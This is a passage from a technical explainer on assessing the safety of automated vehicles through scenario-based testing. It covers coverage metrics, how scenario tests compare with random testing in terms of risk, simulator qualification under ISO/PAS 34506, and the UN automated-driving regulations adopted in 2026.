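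The exact figures are also uncertain. Roßberg and colleagues ran fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right were about equally common, so the category frequencies don't match those in real traffic. Their network assigns each scenario to the most similar category, however poor the match, so it would put a car driving the wrong way in one of the 64 existing categories instead of counting it as a new type. To notice such a case, engineers would also have to check how well each scenario fits its category.

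The table doesn't show how similar the scenarios within each category are. Roßberg and colleagues measured how far each scenario differed from the typical example of its category. On new data, this error was 4.40 with 64 categories and 2.70 with 253. Broader categories therefore group less similar scenarios together, so passing a test in one scenario is weaker evidence about the others in its category. The researchers found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

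### Lists of ten, fifty and two hundred types

Regulators and researchers have also written finite lists of scenarios by hand. DGITM, the French ministry's transport department, compares several of them. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets a minimum of about ten scenarios, which manufacturers must supplement with others. The 2018 work by NHTSA, the American regulator, lists about 50 functional scenarios, based on situations that preceded crashes in the United States.

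In September 2024, DGITM asked representatives of French ministries and technical organisations to write their own lists of scenarios in seven families: driving-test manoeuvres, common accidents, intersections, pedestrians and cyclists away from intersections, secondary accidents, situations that call for caution, and courtesy. The lists have more than 200 entries, with some overlap, and go beyond the existing lists. The entries include a cyclist who falls off just ahead, a group of people whose banners block the view, and a puddle that the car should cross slowly to avoid splashing pedestrians.

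A company that tested only the ten scenario types on a short list would score 100% on that list. If all ten also appeared on two longer lists, it would score 20% on a list of 50 and less than 5% on the French list, which has more than 200. But the French list is not necessarily twenty times as complete as the short one, because its entries are narrower. For example, it has separate entries for a car that cuts in across several lanes and one that cuts in at a very different speed, while a shorter list might include both under "cut-in".

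DGITM suggests using such lists to look for gaps in a manufacturer's analysis. If a listed scenario can occur within a system's ODD and the manufacturer hasn't considered it, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer has overlooked other foreseeable situations too. This inference holds even if the list is incomplete. However, a manufacturer that has considered every listed scenario may still have missed others that aren't on the list.

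The European Commission's research centre prefers to build scenarios by combining descriptors, such as kinds of road user, manoeuvres and weather. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* that if engineers cannot describe a newly recorded scenario with the existing descriptors, they can add the missing one. Combining it with all the others produces further scenarios that nobody has recorded. Ciuffo and colleagues offer no method for turning these combinations into a concrete catalogue of tests.

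A company's coverage can fall without its cars becoming less safe. Suppose it has defined 1,200 scenario types from ten kinds of road user, 20 manoeuvres and six combinations of weather and light, and has tested them all. If one of its cars then records a horse-drawn carriage, adding this eleventh kind of road user creates 120 new types and lowers coverage from 100% to 91%.

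## From test results to an estimate of risk

To use scenario tests to estimate how often its cars will crash, a company needs to know how often the cars fail in each type of scenario and how often that type occurs on the road. Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine these numbers in a simple model. The model also describes test miles, so it allows a direct comparison of scenario-based and distance-based testing.

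### One failure rate for both methods

In this model, driving is a long series of concrete scenarios drawn at random according to the operational profile. A test fleet encounters a random sample of them as it drives. Scenario-based testing divides the same scenarios into types and picks some from each.

Both methods can then address the same quantity, the **probability of failure per scenario** (pfs). This is the chance that the ADS fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Adding up over the scenario types gives

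pfs = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the share of traffic scenarios that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the chance that the car fails in a scenario of that type. "Failure" again means whatever event the assessor has chosen to count.

The model simplifies driving, since real scenarios overlap, for example when one car cuts in while another brakes, and a single fault may cause several failures in a row. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a whole trip would be a better unit than a scenario, and what pfs society should accept. Crash statistics for human drivers are per mile, so an assessor who uses them must also know how many scenarios a car meets in a mile.

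### Full coverage and an unacceptable total

Suppose a motorway system meets only three types of scenario, at a rate of one scenario per mile. The assessor accepts at most 2 crashes per million scenarios, or one every 500,000 miles, which is close to the American rate of police-reported crashes. The car's true failure rates, which nobody knows, are these:

| Scenario type | Share of traffic | Chance of a crash in one scenario | Crashes per million scenarios of all types |
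|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.0 |
| Cut-in | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9 |

The car will crash about once every 50,000 miles, ten times as often as the assessor accepts. If testers draw 100 concrete scenarios from each of all three scenario types, the car has an 89% chance of passing all 300 tests.

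A failed test will most likely involve the stationary vehicle, because that scenario type has the highest failure rate. But eliminating these failures would lower the total only from 19.9 to 18.9. Nearly half of the crashes come from following another car, even though tests of that scenario almost never fail.

With 95% confidence, the 300 passes show only that the pfs is below about 2.7%. The limit is this high because any failures could all be in the most common scenario type, which had only 100 tests. Passing 300 scenarios drawn at random from traffic would have given a limit of 1%. Lowering the limit to 2 in a million would take 1.5 million random scenarios without a crash.

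The total also depends on each scenario type's share of traffic. If the same car moves to a motorway with twice as many cut-ins and correspondingly less following, its pfs rises to 28.8 per million. The sum also leaves out any type that nobody has listed. In the earlier example of 5,000 recordings, unseen types made up an estimated 0.24% of traffic. If the car crashed in one in 100 of those scenarios, they would add 24 crashes per million, more than the three known types together in the original traffic mix.

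The scenario parameters θ for each test must also come from random draws or importance sampling. A search for failures concentrates on values of θ that cause crashes, so the share of its tests that end in a crash does not estimate the failure rate.

### Which method leaves the safer car

Testing also changes the car, because engineers repair the faults it reveals. A method that measures risk poorly might therefore still be better at reducing it. To compare how well the methods reduce risk, Zhao and colleagues used a model of software testing from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998).

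Suppose the car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share q of traffic scenarios. Each random test therefore has a chance q of revealing it, and all t tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. If they miss it, the pfs remains q. If they find it, engineers repair it and the pfs drops to zero. On average, the pfs after testing is

q(1 − q)^t

Let d be the chance that one scenario test reveals the fault. The average pfs after t scenario tests is then

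q(1 − d)^t

The two expressions differ only in d and q, so for the same number of tests, scenario-based testing leaves the safer car only if d is greater than q. These are the results of 10,000 tests for a fault that affects one traffic scenario in 10,000:

| Method | Chance that one test reveals the fault | Chance that the fault survives | Average pfs left, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
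| Well-aimed scenario tests | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| Badly aimed scenario tests | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 90 |

Well-aimed tests are far better. But d depends on a fault that the testers haven't found yet, so they can't know beforehand how well their tests are aimed.

After 10,000 random tests, the average pfs left by a single fault is at most about 37 per million, however common or rare the fault is. A fault that affects more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios is more dangerous but more likely to be found, while a rarer one is more likely to be missed but does less harm. Scenario-based testing has no such limit. If a fault affects one traffic scenario in 1,000 but no scenario in the catalogue can trigger it, it leaves a pfs of 1,000 per million however many tests the company runs.

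Comparing equal numbers of tests may be unfair, because a simulated scenario costs far less than one met on the road. Frankl and colleagues show that for small probabilities, the comparison depends on the chance per test multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows. If a company can simulate 1,000 scenarios for the price of one on the road, scenario tests can be more effective even when d is several hundred times smaller than q. Part of this advantage comes from simulation itself, though, since a simulator can also generate random traffic.

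The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair is complete and causes no new faults. Frankl and colleagues warn that knowing where a failed test came from can lead to an incomplete repair. Suppose a car hits a grey lorry in a cut-in test because its camera doesn't recognise the lorry. Engineers might adjust how the car responds to cut-ins so that it passes the test, but the car would still not recognise a grey lorry standing in its lane.

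### A fault in only one scenario type

Some faults affect many types of scenario. For example, a camera that misses grey lorries will miss them in cut-ins, in queues and at junctions. Other faults occur in only one type, and the risk they add depends on how often that type occurs in traffic.

Suppose testers divide t tests equally among n types and, within each type, draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. The type with the fault gets t/n tests. If testers instead drew all t tests at random from traffic, that type would get p × t on average, where p is its share of traffic. Scenario-based testing therefore has the advantage if p is less than 1/n, and random testing has the advantage if p is greater. With 20 types, the threshold is 5% of traffic.

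Here are two such faults, with 10,000 tests by each method and 20 types:

| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.1% | 50% |
| Failure rate within the type | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| pfs before testing, per million | 10 | 500 |
| Tests of this type: random / scenario-based | 10 / 500 | 5,000 / 500 |
| Chance that the fault survives: random / scenario-based | 90% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 61% |
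| Average pfs left, per million: random / scenario-based | 9.0 / 0.07 | 3.4 / 303 |

Suppose one car has both faults. Each method has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them, so the methods are equally good by that measure. But random testing leaves an average pfs of 12 per million, while scenario-based testing leaves 303 per million because it usually finds the rare fault but often misses the common one.

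This disadvantage comes from giving every type the same number of tests. If testers instead give each type a number proportional to its share of traffic, they are never less likely to find a fault than with random draws, but hardly more likely, since the rare type then gets 10 tests, as it does on average in random traffic. Testers can also split the budget between 5,000 random tests and 250 tests of each type. This avoids both of the likely misses, finding each of the two faults more than 90% of the time, but it leaves an average pfs of 33 per million, which is worse than random testing alone for this car.

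The comparison counts all failures equally. If the fault in the common type causes only scraped bumpers and the fault in the rare type causes deaths, scenario-based testing is better because it leaves 0.07 fatal failures per million scenarios instead of 9. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for consequences and suggest applying the model separately to each level of severity.

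### Repairing many faults to little effect

Real systems have many faults, each with its own q and d, so the expected pfs is the sum of q(1 − d)^t over all of them. A testing method can therefore succeed at finding faults but hardly improve the car.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a study of large IBM software systems by Edward Adams. More than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing dozens of those may do less good than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. (In a fleet of 10,000 cars that drive all the time, a 5,000-year fault still appears twice a year, so a large operator can't ignore it.)

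In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding faults and engineers keep repairing them, but the failure rate in service barely falls. This happens when a testing method is good at revealing rare faults but poor at revealing common ones. A search program that rewards unusual crashes could easily have this weakness, and a rising count of repaired faults would not show it.

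The better method can also change during testing. In one of their numerical examples, a program has 20 faults, each in its own part of the input space. One fault causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and the other 19 in 1 of every 10,000 each. The directed tests, which are the equivalent of scenario tests, are good at revealing the common fault and very poor at revealing the others:

| Number of tests | Failures per 10,000 inputs after random testing and repair | After directed testing and repair |
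|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 19 |

Directed testing does better at first because it quickly removes the worst fault. After that it finds almost nothing, while random testing slowly removes the rest. A sensible tester would switch to random testing at some point, but the right time depends on which faults remain, and the tester doesn't know that.

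Random testing also has limited use when a system is extremely reliable. If the remaining faults cause a crash once in 100 million miles, a test fleet will probably find none of them. Frankl and colleagues conclude that directed testing is then the only hope of improving the system further, but that it can't demonstrate the improvement.

### An older dispute about software

Software engineers argued about this long before driverless cars. Partition testing, the counterpart of scenario-based testing, divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries a few from each. In a comparison Duran and Ntafos published in 1984, it was barely better at finding failures than random inputs, though it seems as if it should be clearly better. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, tried to find out why the advantage was so small.

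They simulated programs with different numbers of input classes and different failure rates, and compared how likely random testing and partition testing were to find at least one failure. When they varied the settings of Duran and Ntafos's model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. With the original settings, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes.

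Suppose a program's inputs fall into 100 equally common classes, and the program always fails in one class and never in the others. This case favours partition testing as much as possible. One test per class is certain to find the failure, but 100 random tests still find it 63% of the time.

Hamlet and Taylor found that partition testing had a clear advantage over random testing only when it put more tests where failures were likely. The similarity of inputs within a class mattered much less. This is a problem for scenario catalogues, which engineers usually design to cover all of traffic with groups of similar scenarios. By this result, such a catalogue does little to find faults unless the testers also have a good idea of where the car is likely to fail.

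Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which means extra tests for code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code changed late. A company testing a driverless car could likewise run pedestrian scenarios more often after retraining the software that recognises pedestrians. That should raise d, but only for the kinds of fault the engineers suspect.

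Their stronger criticism concerns tests that find no failures. If a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, we can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million random tests, and a clever choice of classes can't make up for that difference.

They also distrust release tests that consist of old debugging tests. Once engineers have repaired the faults that those tests revealed, passing them reveals little about other faults. A company can keep a library of every scenario its car has ever failed and run it before each release to check whether the old repairs still work. This is useful because an update can undo a repair, but a perfect score isn't evidence of a low failure rate.

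Hamlet and Taylor still called partition testing an essential part of software development and the only way to target catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random testing would reveal them too late.

### Converting scenarios into miles

Scenario tests can be expressed as an equivalent mileage, because regulators and the public are used to thinking in miles. In the Michigan recordings, a slower car cut in about every 7.6 miles. A million simulated cut-ins, sampled to match those recordings, would correspond to about 7.6 million miles of driving as far as cut-ins are concerned.

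Adding together the equivalent mileage for different scenario types can exaggerate the result. Suppose ten scenario types make up all of driving, each occurs once every 10 miles, and the car passes 100,000 tests of each. The tests of each type are equivalent to a million miles of driving. The total for all ten types is also a million miles, not 10 million, because a million ordinary miles would include 100,000 scenarios of each type.

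If the testers ran only 10,000 tests of one type, those tests would be equivalent to 100,000 miles, and so would the whole set, because all the car's failures could be in that type and tests of the other nine types can't rule that out. In the motorway example with three types, the 300 tests were equivalent to only 111 miles, because the car would meet 100 scenarios of the most common type in that distance.

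The conversion assumes that the list includes every scenario type that matters, that the recorded frequencies hold where the car will drive, and that conditions in the tests of each type are distributed as they are in real traffic. It also assumes that each run provides new information. If a simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, running each of 10,000 scenarios ten times provides no more information than running each once.

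The frequency of a scenario type is itself an estimate, and ISO 21448 includes a way to allow for its uncertainty. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, engineers split the rate of hazardous behaviour into the rate of the triggering event and the chance that the system then behaves hazardously. They estimate each separately and add the two chances of error. Suppose testers record 1,000 cut-ins in 7,600 miles, then simulate a million cut-ins without a crash. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of error, they can claim with 95% confidence that crashes from cut-ins happen less than once in 1.9 million miles. If they knew the frequency of cut-ins exactly, the same simulations would let them claim less than one crash in 2.5 million miles.

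This works well when the triggering event is common enough to count. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that if the estimates come from an earlier version of the system, no established method can adjust them for the new one. They also cite a warning by Putze and others that an automated system may influence the situations it gets into. For example, other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a cautious car that leaves a long gap. The figure of 7.6 miles comes from human drivers in Michigan, so it may be wrong for the automated car even on the same roads.

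Importance sampling also yields an equivalent mileage, as *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes, but the number of ordinary miles that one simulated mile replaces depends on the event counted. In Ding Zhao and colleagues' study of cut-ins, one simulated mile replaced 2,770 ordinary miles when they counted how often the car came too close, and about 11,700 when they counted crashes, with the same car and scenario type. A company that announces a billion equivalent miles should therefore state which event it counted, in which scenario types and with which version of the software.

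To convert a rate of failures per mile into a rate of harm, ISO 21448 suggests multiplying it by the chance that the failure happens where it could hurt someone, the chance that nobody can then control the situation, and the chance that the result is serious enough to count. For example, a car might brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and someone is hurt in 20% of the resulting collisions, then one needless braking in 500 injures someone. If the assessor accepts one such injury per 100 million miles, the car may brake needlessly once every 200,000 miles, which is far easier to test. The reduction in testing depends entirely on those three percentages. Engineers also have to add the risk from any other kinds of failure that can injure people.

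### Sampling noise and simulator bias

Most scenario tests take place in simulation, so the failure rate they give is the rate in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate and one from the road into three parts:

difference = (simulated estimate − true simulated rate) + (true simulated rate − true road rate) + (true road rate − road estimate)

The first and last parts are sampling noise. More simulated runs reduce one, and more road driving reduces the other. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which testers can reduce only by improving the simulator.

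Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimate is within a chosen distance of the road estimate, with a chosen level of confidence. They illustrate this with invented data on near misses, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a confidence of 95%:

| Step | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence that the estimates agree within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
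| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| More simulated runs | the same | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | the same | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95% |

The confidence comes from treating both estimates as normally distributed. In the first comparison they differ by 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88 points. Most of that error comes from the road estimate, which is based on only 500 scenarios, so running the simulator longer reduces it only a little.

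After the improvement, the simulator passes, and the testers run it 50,000 times. They count 1,415 near misses, which gives a rate of 2.83% and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3%.

That narrow interval describes the simulator, and it excludes the 3.4% seen on the road. Allowing for the accepted tolerance of 2 percentage points widens it to between 0.7% and 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5%, so by this calculation the 50,000 simulated runs added nothing to what the testers knew about the road. The runs can add something only if the tolerance is tighter or there are separate reasons to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues say that scaling up requires such reasons, for example good evidence for the physical models and for the quality of the simulator's development.

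The simulator also passed very narrowly, and would have failed with 57 near misses instead of 58. The adjustment may not have improved it, either. If the true rate on the road were 2.25%, as in the first simulation, 500 road scenarios would contain 17 or more near misses about 6% of the time. In that case, the engineers would have adjusted an accurate simulator to match a chance excess of near misses.

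### Why agreement proves little when failures are rare

Near misses are common in this example, but the assessor cares most about crashes. If the car crashes in one road scenario in 10,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no crash. If the simulator produces no crashes either, both estimates of the crash rate are zero. They would also match if the simulator left out rain, glare and every other condition in which the car crashes.

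The formula estimates sampling noise from the number of failures, so if neither sample contains a failure, it gives zero noise and 100% confidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would also be too loose for a crash rate of 0.01%, since a simulator could pass even if the car crashed 200 times as often in it as on the road. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in a real safety case.

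To compare crash rates properly, testers would need crashes on the road. Recording ten would take about 100,000 road scenarios at this rate, and more for a safer car, which is the kind of extensive driving the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

A simulated car and a real one can also fail equally often but in different conditions. The simulated car might crash in heavy rain, where the real one copes, and never crash in low sun, where the real one does. These two errors could cancel out in the total failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't want their measure to replace other comparisons, such as checking whether the system gives similar outputs for a real scene and its simulated copy. They also consider the second error more serious. Because of the first, engineers would spend some time on a problem that doesn't exist, which a company may tolerate, but overlooking the danger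 in low sun could be catastrophic.

They suggest a Bayesian version as future work. The assessor would state how confident they are that the car's failure rate on the road is no higher than in the simulator. The methods for reusing miles driven before a software update, including conservative Bayesian inference, could then combine simulated and real evidence. This would make the argument explicit, but someone would still have to justify the stated confidence.

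### ISO/PAS 34506 and the qualification of simulators

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, is the first internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator is good enough for safety tests (ISO, 2026). It sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a virtual test environment, the complete set-up in which an ADS drives through simulated scenarios.

According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, qualification has three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process its makers used to develop it, and the way testers use it. Looking at all three is sensible because comparing results can prove little when failures are rare. A simulator may match the road in every available comparison even though its makers developed it carelessly. A tester may also take a simulator that is accurate for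 braking on dry motorways and use it for snow.

The document applies to open-loop tests, in which the system responds to fixed inputs, and to closed-loop tests, in which its actions affect what happens next. ISO's summary of an earlier draft gives examples that range from testing software alone to connecting real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulation. Each kind of test leaves out something different. For instance, a test of the planning software alone can't reveal that the real brakes respond late.

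ISO/PAS 34506 doesn't cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of a radar or of the vehicle's movements, and it doesn't evaluate how the ADS drives. A qualified environment is therefore not evidence that a car is safe. Engineers have to validate the sensor models, which must reproduce glare and fog, by other means.

Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, who led the work on the standard, had earlier developed a qualification procedure with colleagues, described in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*. They based it on the operational design domain and the purpose of the test, and checked it against physical tests on Transport Canada's track. A track allows a close comparison because testers can repeat the same manoeuvre there and in simulation. But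 they can stage only situations they have thought of, so good agreement on the track is weaker evidence about how well the simulation represents other traffic situations.

The standard arrived in time for UN Regulation No. 185, the binding version of the rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. Highways News reports that ISO/PAS 34506 can help them show this but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of automated driving that contributed to the standard, welcomed it and hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

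## What coverage of scenario types supports in a safety case

Even with a credible simulator, a company still has to argue from its test results to the safety of its vehicle on the road. Suppose it has built a driverless shuttle that runs between a railway station and a hospital at up to 40 km/h. The company has listed 60 scenario types, and the shuttle has passed 200 tests of each. To conclude that the shuttle is safe enough for service, the company needs six premises:

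1. The operational design domain (ODD) correctly describes the conditions in which the shuttle will drive.
2. The catalogue contains every reasonably foreseeable scenario type within the ODD.
3. The tests of each type represent the ways in which it occurs in traffic.
4. The pass criteria separate safe driving from unsafe driving.
5. The results hold on the road as well as in the simulator and on the track.
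6. The remaining risk is acceptable.

A coverage score of 100% does not establish any of these. It shows only that the company tested every type on its own list.

All six premises have to be true, so doubts about them add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six hold is about 74% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 70% if they are not. To guarantee at least 95% confidence in the whole argument, the assessor would have to be more than 99% sure of every premise.

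### Where the vehicle will drive

The main evidence for the ODD is the manufacturer's own description. AVSC, an industry group that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, argues that only the manufacturer can supply this description, because an ODD depends on the technology and the business model, and a third party cannot work out all of it by testing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, adds that manufacturers have a good reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate.

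A precise description of the ODD can still be wrong. Suppose it says that a street on the shuttle's route has two open lanes, but on Fridays a market takes up one of them. The shuttle then drives among stalls and shoppers, and the company has no tests for this because the market is in neither the ODD nor the catalogue. A survey of the route from Monday to Thursday would not reveal the mistake.

Conditions also change after approval. The European Commission's 2026 rules for cars that park themselves require a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. That process would probably cover a new ramp in a car park, but not a change that nobody reports to the manufacturer.

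### Gaps in the catalogue

Companies defend the completeness of a catalogue by pointing to the variety of its sources. These include crash data, driving experience, expert opinion and risk analysis, according to DGITM's summary of the EU regulation. More sources make an omission less likely, but a single missing scenario type makes the premise that the catalogue is complete false.

DGITM also warns that general methods of generating scenarios do not demonstrate safety. They leave three things unverified:

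- whether the designers have left out a reasonably foreseeable scenario;
- whether the design includes a response to every foreseeable scenario;
- whether that response is safe enough.

The shuttle company could fail on any of these. It might not have thought of a patient in a wheelchair who uses the road because a delivery van blocks the pavement. It might have listed an ambulance approaching from behind but given the shuttle no way to pull over. Or the shuttle might pull over for the ambulance but hit a cyclist while doing so. DGITM proposes finite lists of scenarios as a check on the first two points but does not expect them to settle the third.

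An independent list also allows a rough estimate of how many types are missing. Suppose an outside team lists 40 types for the same route without seeing the company's catalogue, and 36 of them are among the company's 60. The company seems to have found 90% of all types, which would total about 67. Of the roughly seven it missed, the outside team has named four, and about three are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

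The estimate assumes that the two teams think independently, which is doubtful. The true number of missing types is probably higher, because teams that both remember the cyclist may also both forget the Friday market. Sharing scenarios improves everyone's catalogue but makes the catalogues less independent. In September 2026, a UN working party set up a task force on the exchange of scenario-relevant information, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If companies build their catalogues from the same material, agreement between them will be weaker evidence that they are complete.

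### From a listed type to a safe response

Even when a scenario type is on the list, the tests may cover only part of it. The EU's rules for self-parking cars include a test in which the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", placed in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer specifies a standing child one metre tall, the car could pass in every position and still run over a crawling toddler. The approval authority therefore has to check that the object is small enough, as well as that the car stopped for it.

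Generalising from one test to others of the same type is harder with newer end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan raised concerns about such systems in October 2026, including limited insight into their decisions and difficulty reproducing their behaviour. If repeating a test can give a different result, a single pass is weak evidence even about that concrete scenario, so testers need several runs of each scenario before they can extend the result to similar ones.

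Pass criteria need their own evidence. One way to check a criticality metric is to measure how well it separates crashes from normal driving. The European Commission presented such a check in October 2026, using American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that the metric ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving. Time to collision therefore ranks about one such pair in six wrongly. This accuracy is useful for noticing trends in a fleet but a poor basis for declaring a single run safe.

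There is also no agreed way to measure the human standard that the UN rules require. Under a British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, and could use a reference driver model or an approach based on behaviour. This is reasonable while research continues, but the same run could pass under one manufacturer's criteria and fail under another's.

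### From the simulator to the road

Evidence that simulation results hold on the road comes from comparing the simulator with physical tests and qualifying the whole set-up under a standard such as ISO/PAS 34506. A researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat*, said that software simulation may be enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware failures or delays.

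A single error in the simulator can undermine results in many scenario types at once. If the simulator leaves out a 0.3-second delay in the shuttle's brakes, the real shuttle needs 3.3 metres more than the simulated one to stop from 40 km/h. Every test in which the simulated shuttle braked from that speed and stopped with less than 3.3 metres to spare would have been a collision on the road. If the catalogue has 40 types that involve emergency braking, the company has to check its results in all 40. Testing more scenario types in the same simulator would not have revealed the mistake.

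### What a full score entitles the company to claim

Suppose that the first five premises hold and that the company drew its 200 tests of each type at random from real conditions, for a total of 12,000 passes. Suppose also that the shuttle meets five scenarios per mile and that the most common type makes up 40% of them. With 95% confidence, the results show only that the shuttle fails less than about once every 34 miles, because all of its failures could be in that one type. The company surely has better reasons to trust its shuttle, but they come from its design, more extensive sampling or driving, not from the coverage score.

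On its own, coverage of scenario types supports the claim that the company has not ignored any known type, but not the claim that the crash rate is below a given figure.

The weaker claim is still useful. If a catalogue for a city route contains no cyclists, an assessor can refuse approval before a crash happens. After a crash, investigators can check whether the company had listed that type of scenario. If it had not, the catalogue has a gap. If it had, and the shuttle passed the tests for that type, they should look for unrepresentative tests, lax pass criteria or a faulty simulator.

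The claim also depends on whose knowledge makes a scenario type "known". A company with a short list can truthfully report that it tested every type it knew. The claim is more demanding if "known" includes types in public crash records and regulators' lists, because the company then has to explain why it left any out.

### Who has to prove what

In DGITM's approach, the regulator lists broad families of scenarios that represent the most common situations. The manufacturer defines its ODD, decides which scenarios to consider in the design, and explains which of the regulator's families fall outside the ODD. Within the remaining families, it must justify its choice of the hardest cases.

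For example, the regulator might list "a pedestrian enters the road from behind an obstacle". The shuttle company would have to work out which version of this is hardest for its own vehicle, because the regulator does not know the vehicle's camera well enough to decide. It might be a small child between two tall vans at dusk, or an adult in a reflective jacket if the camera handles reflections badly.

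The burden of proof stays with the manufacturer throughout, even after it has covered every family on the regulator's list.

This is a sensible division of knowledge, but it leaves a conflict of interest, because the company that has to find the hardest cases also benefits if they turn out to be mild. DGITM leaves open which steps a third party should check.

Writing the regulator's list is also difficult. DGITM describes two methods. Experts can select from a large set of systematically generated scenarios, which in theory requires mathematical rigour, or they can rely on their own judgement, which makes it hard to document that the list is representative.

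### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related regulations. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for government approval of vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a different treaty. Its members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), GTR 26 requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release.

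*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. The manufacturer must explain how it selects scenarios and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations, system failures, and cases in which the ADS has to start a fallback response, such as bringing the vehicle to a stop. The safety case counts as robust only if the tests provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

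The duty to state metrics and targets in the test plan prevents a company from later picking whichever metric gives the best score. This matters because one set of 20 tests in the earlier motorway example gave five coverage scores ranging from 0.3% to 100%. However, the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes contain no minimum score, so an assessor still has to decide whether the company's target is reasonable.

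An annex to the regulation allows coverage to refer both to the scenarios used in the tests and to the abilities that the ADS demonstrates in them. For example, if the shuttle meets a cyclist in 50 tests but the cyclist always turns off before the shuttle has to overtake, the tests cover scenarios with cyclists but do not show that the ADS can overtake one.

Assessors must also check that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world tests) is sufficient for the claims in the safety case. Suppose the shuttle company has 100 combinations of scenario type and weather. It tests 95 in simulation and 30 on a track or road, including the five not simulated. Combined coverage is 100%, but 70 of the combinations were tested only in simulation. An assessor should therefore check which pillars cover each combination, as well as the total coverage.

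The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes include real-world results in the combined coverage, so they do not fully support its interpretation that miles driven are not evidence. They imply that total mileage is not enough without an account of the conditions in which the vehicle drove.

### Tests by the authority

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft of GTR 26 left these tests to each country's discretion and did not precisely define their scenarios. It feared that the tests would duplicate the manufacturer's work, and suggested auditing the manufacturer's tests instead.

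Some unpredictability is useful, though, because a manufacturer can tune its vehicle to tests it knows in advance. In April 2026, SAE International proposed that assessors could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges and surroundings of existing tests, as long as the changes were reasonable and the test tools could handle them.

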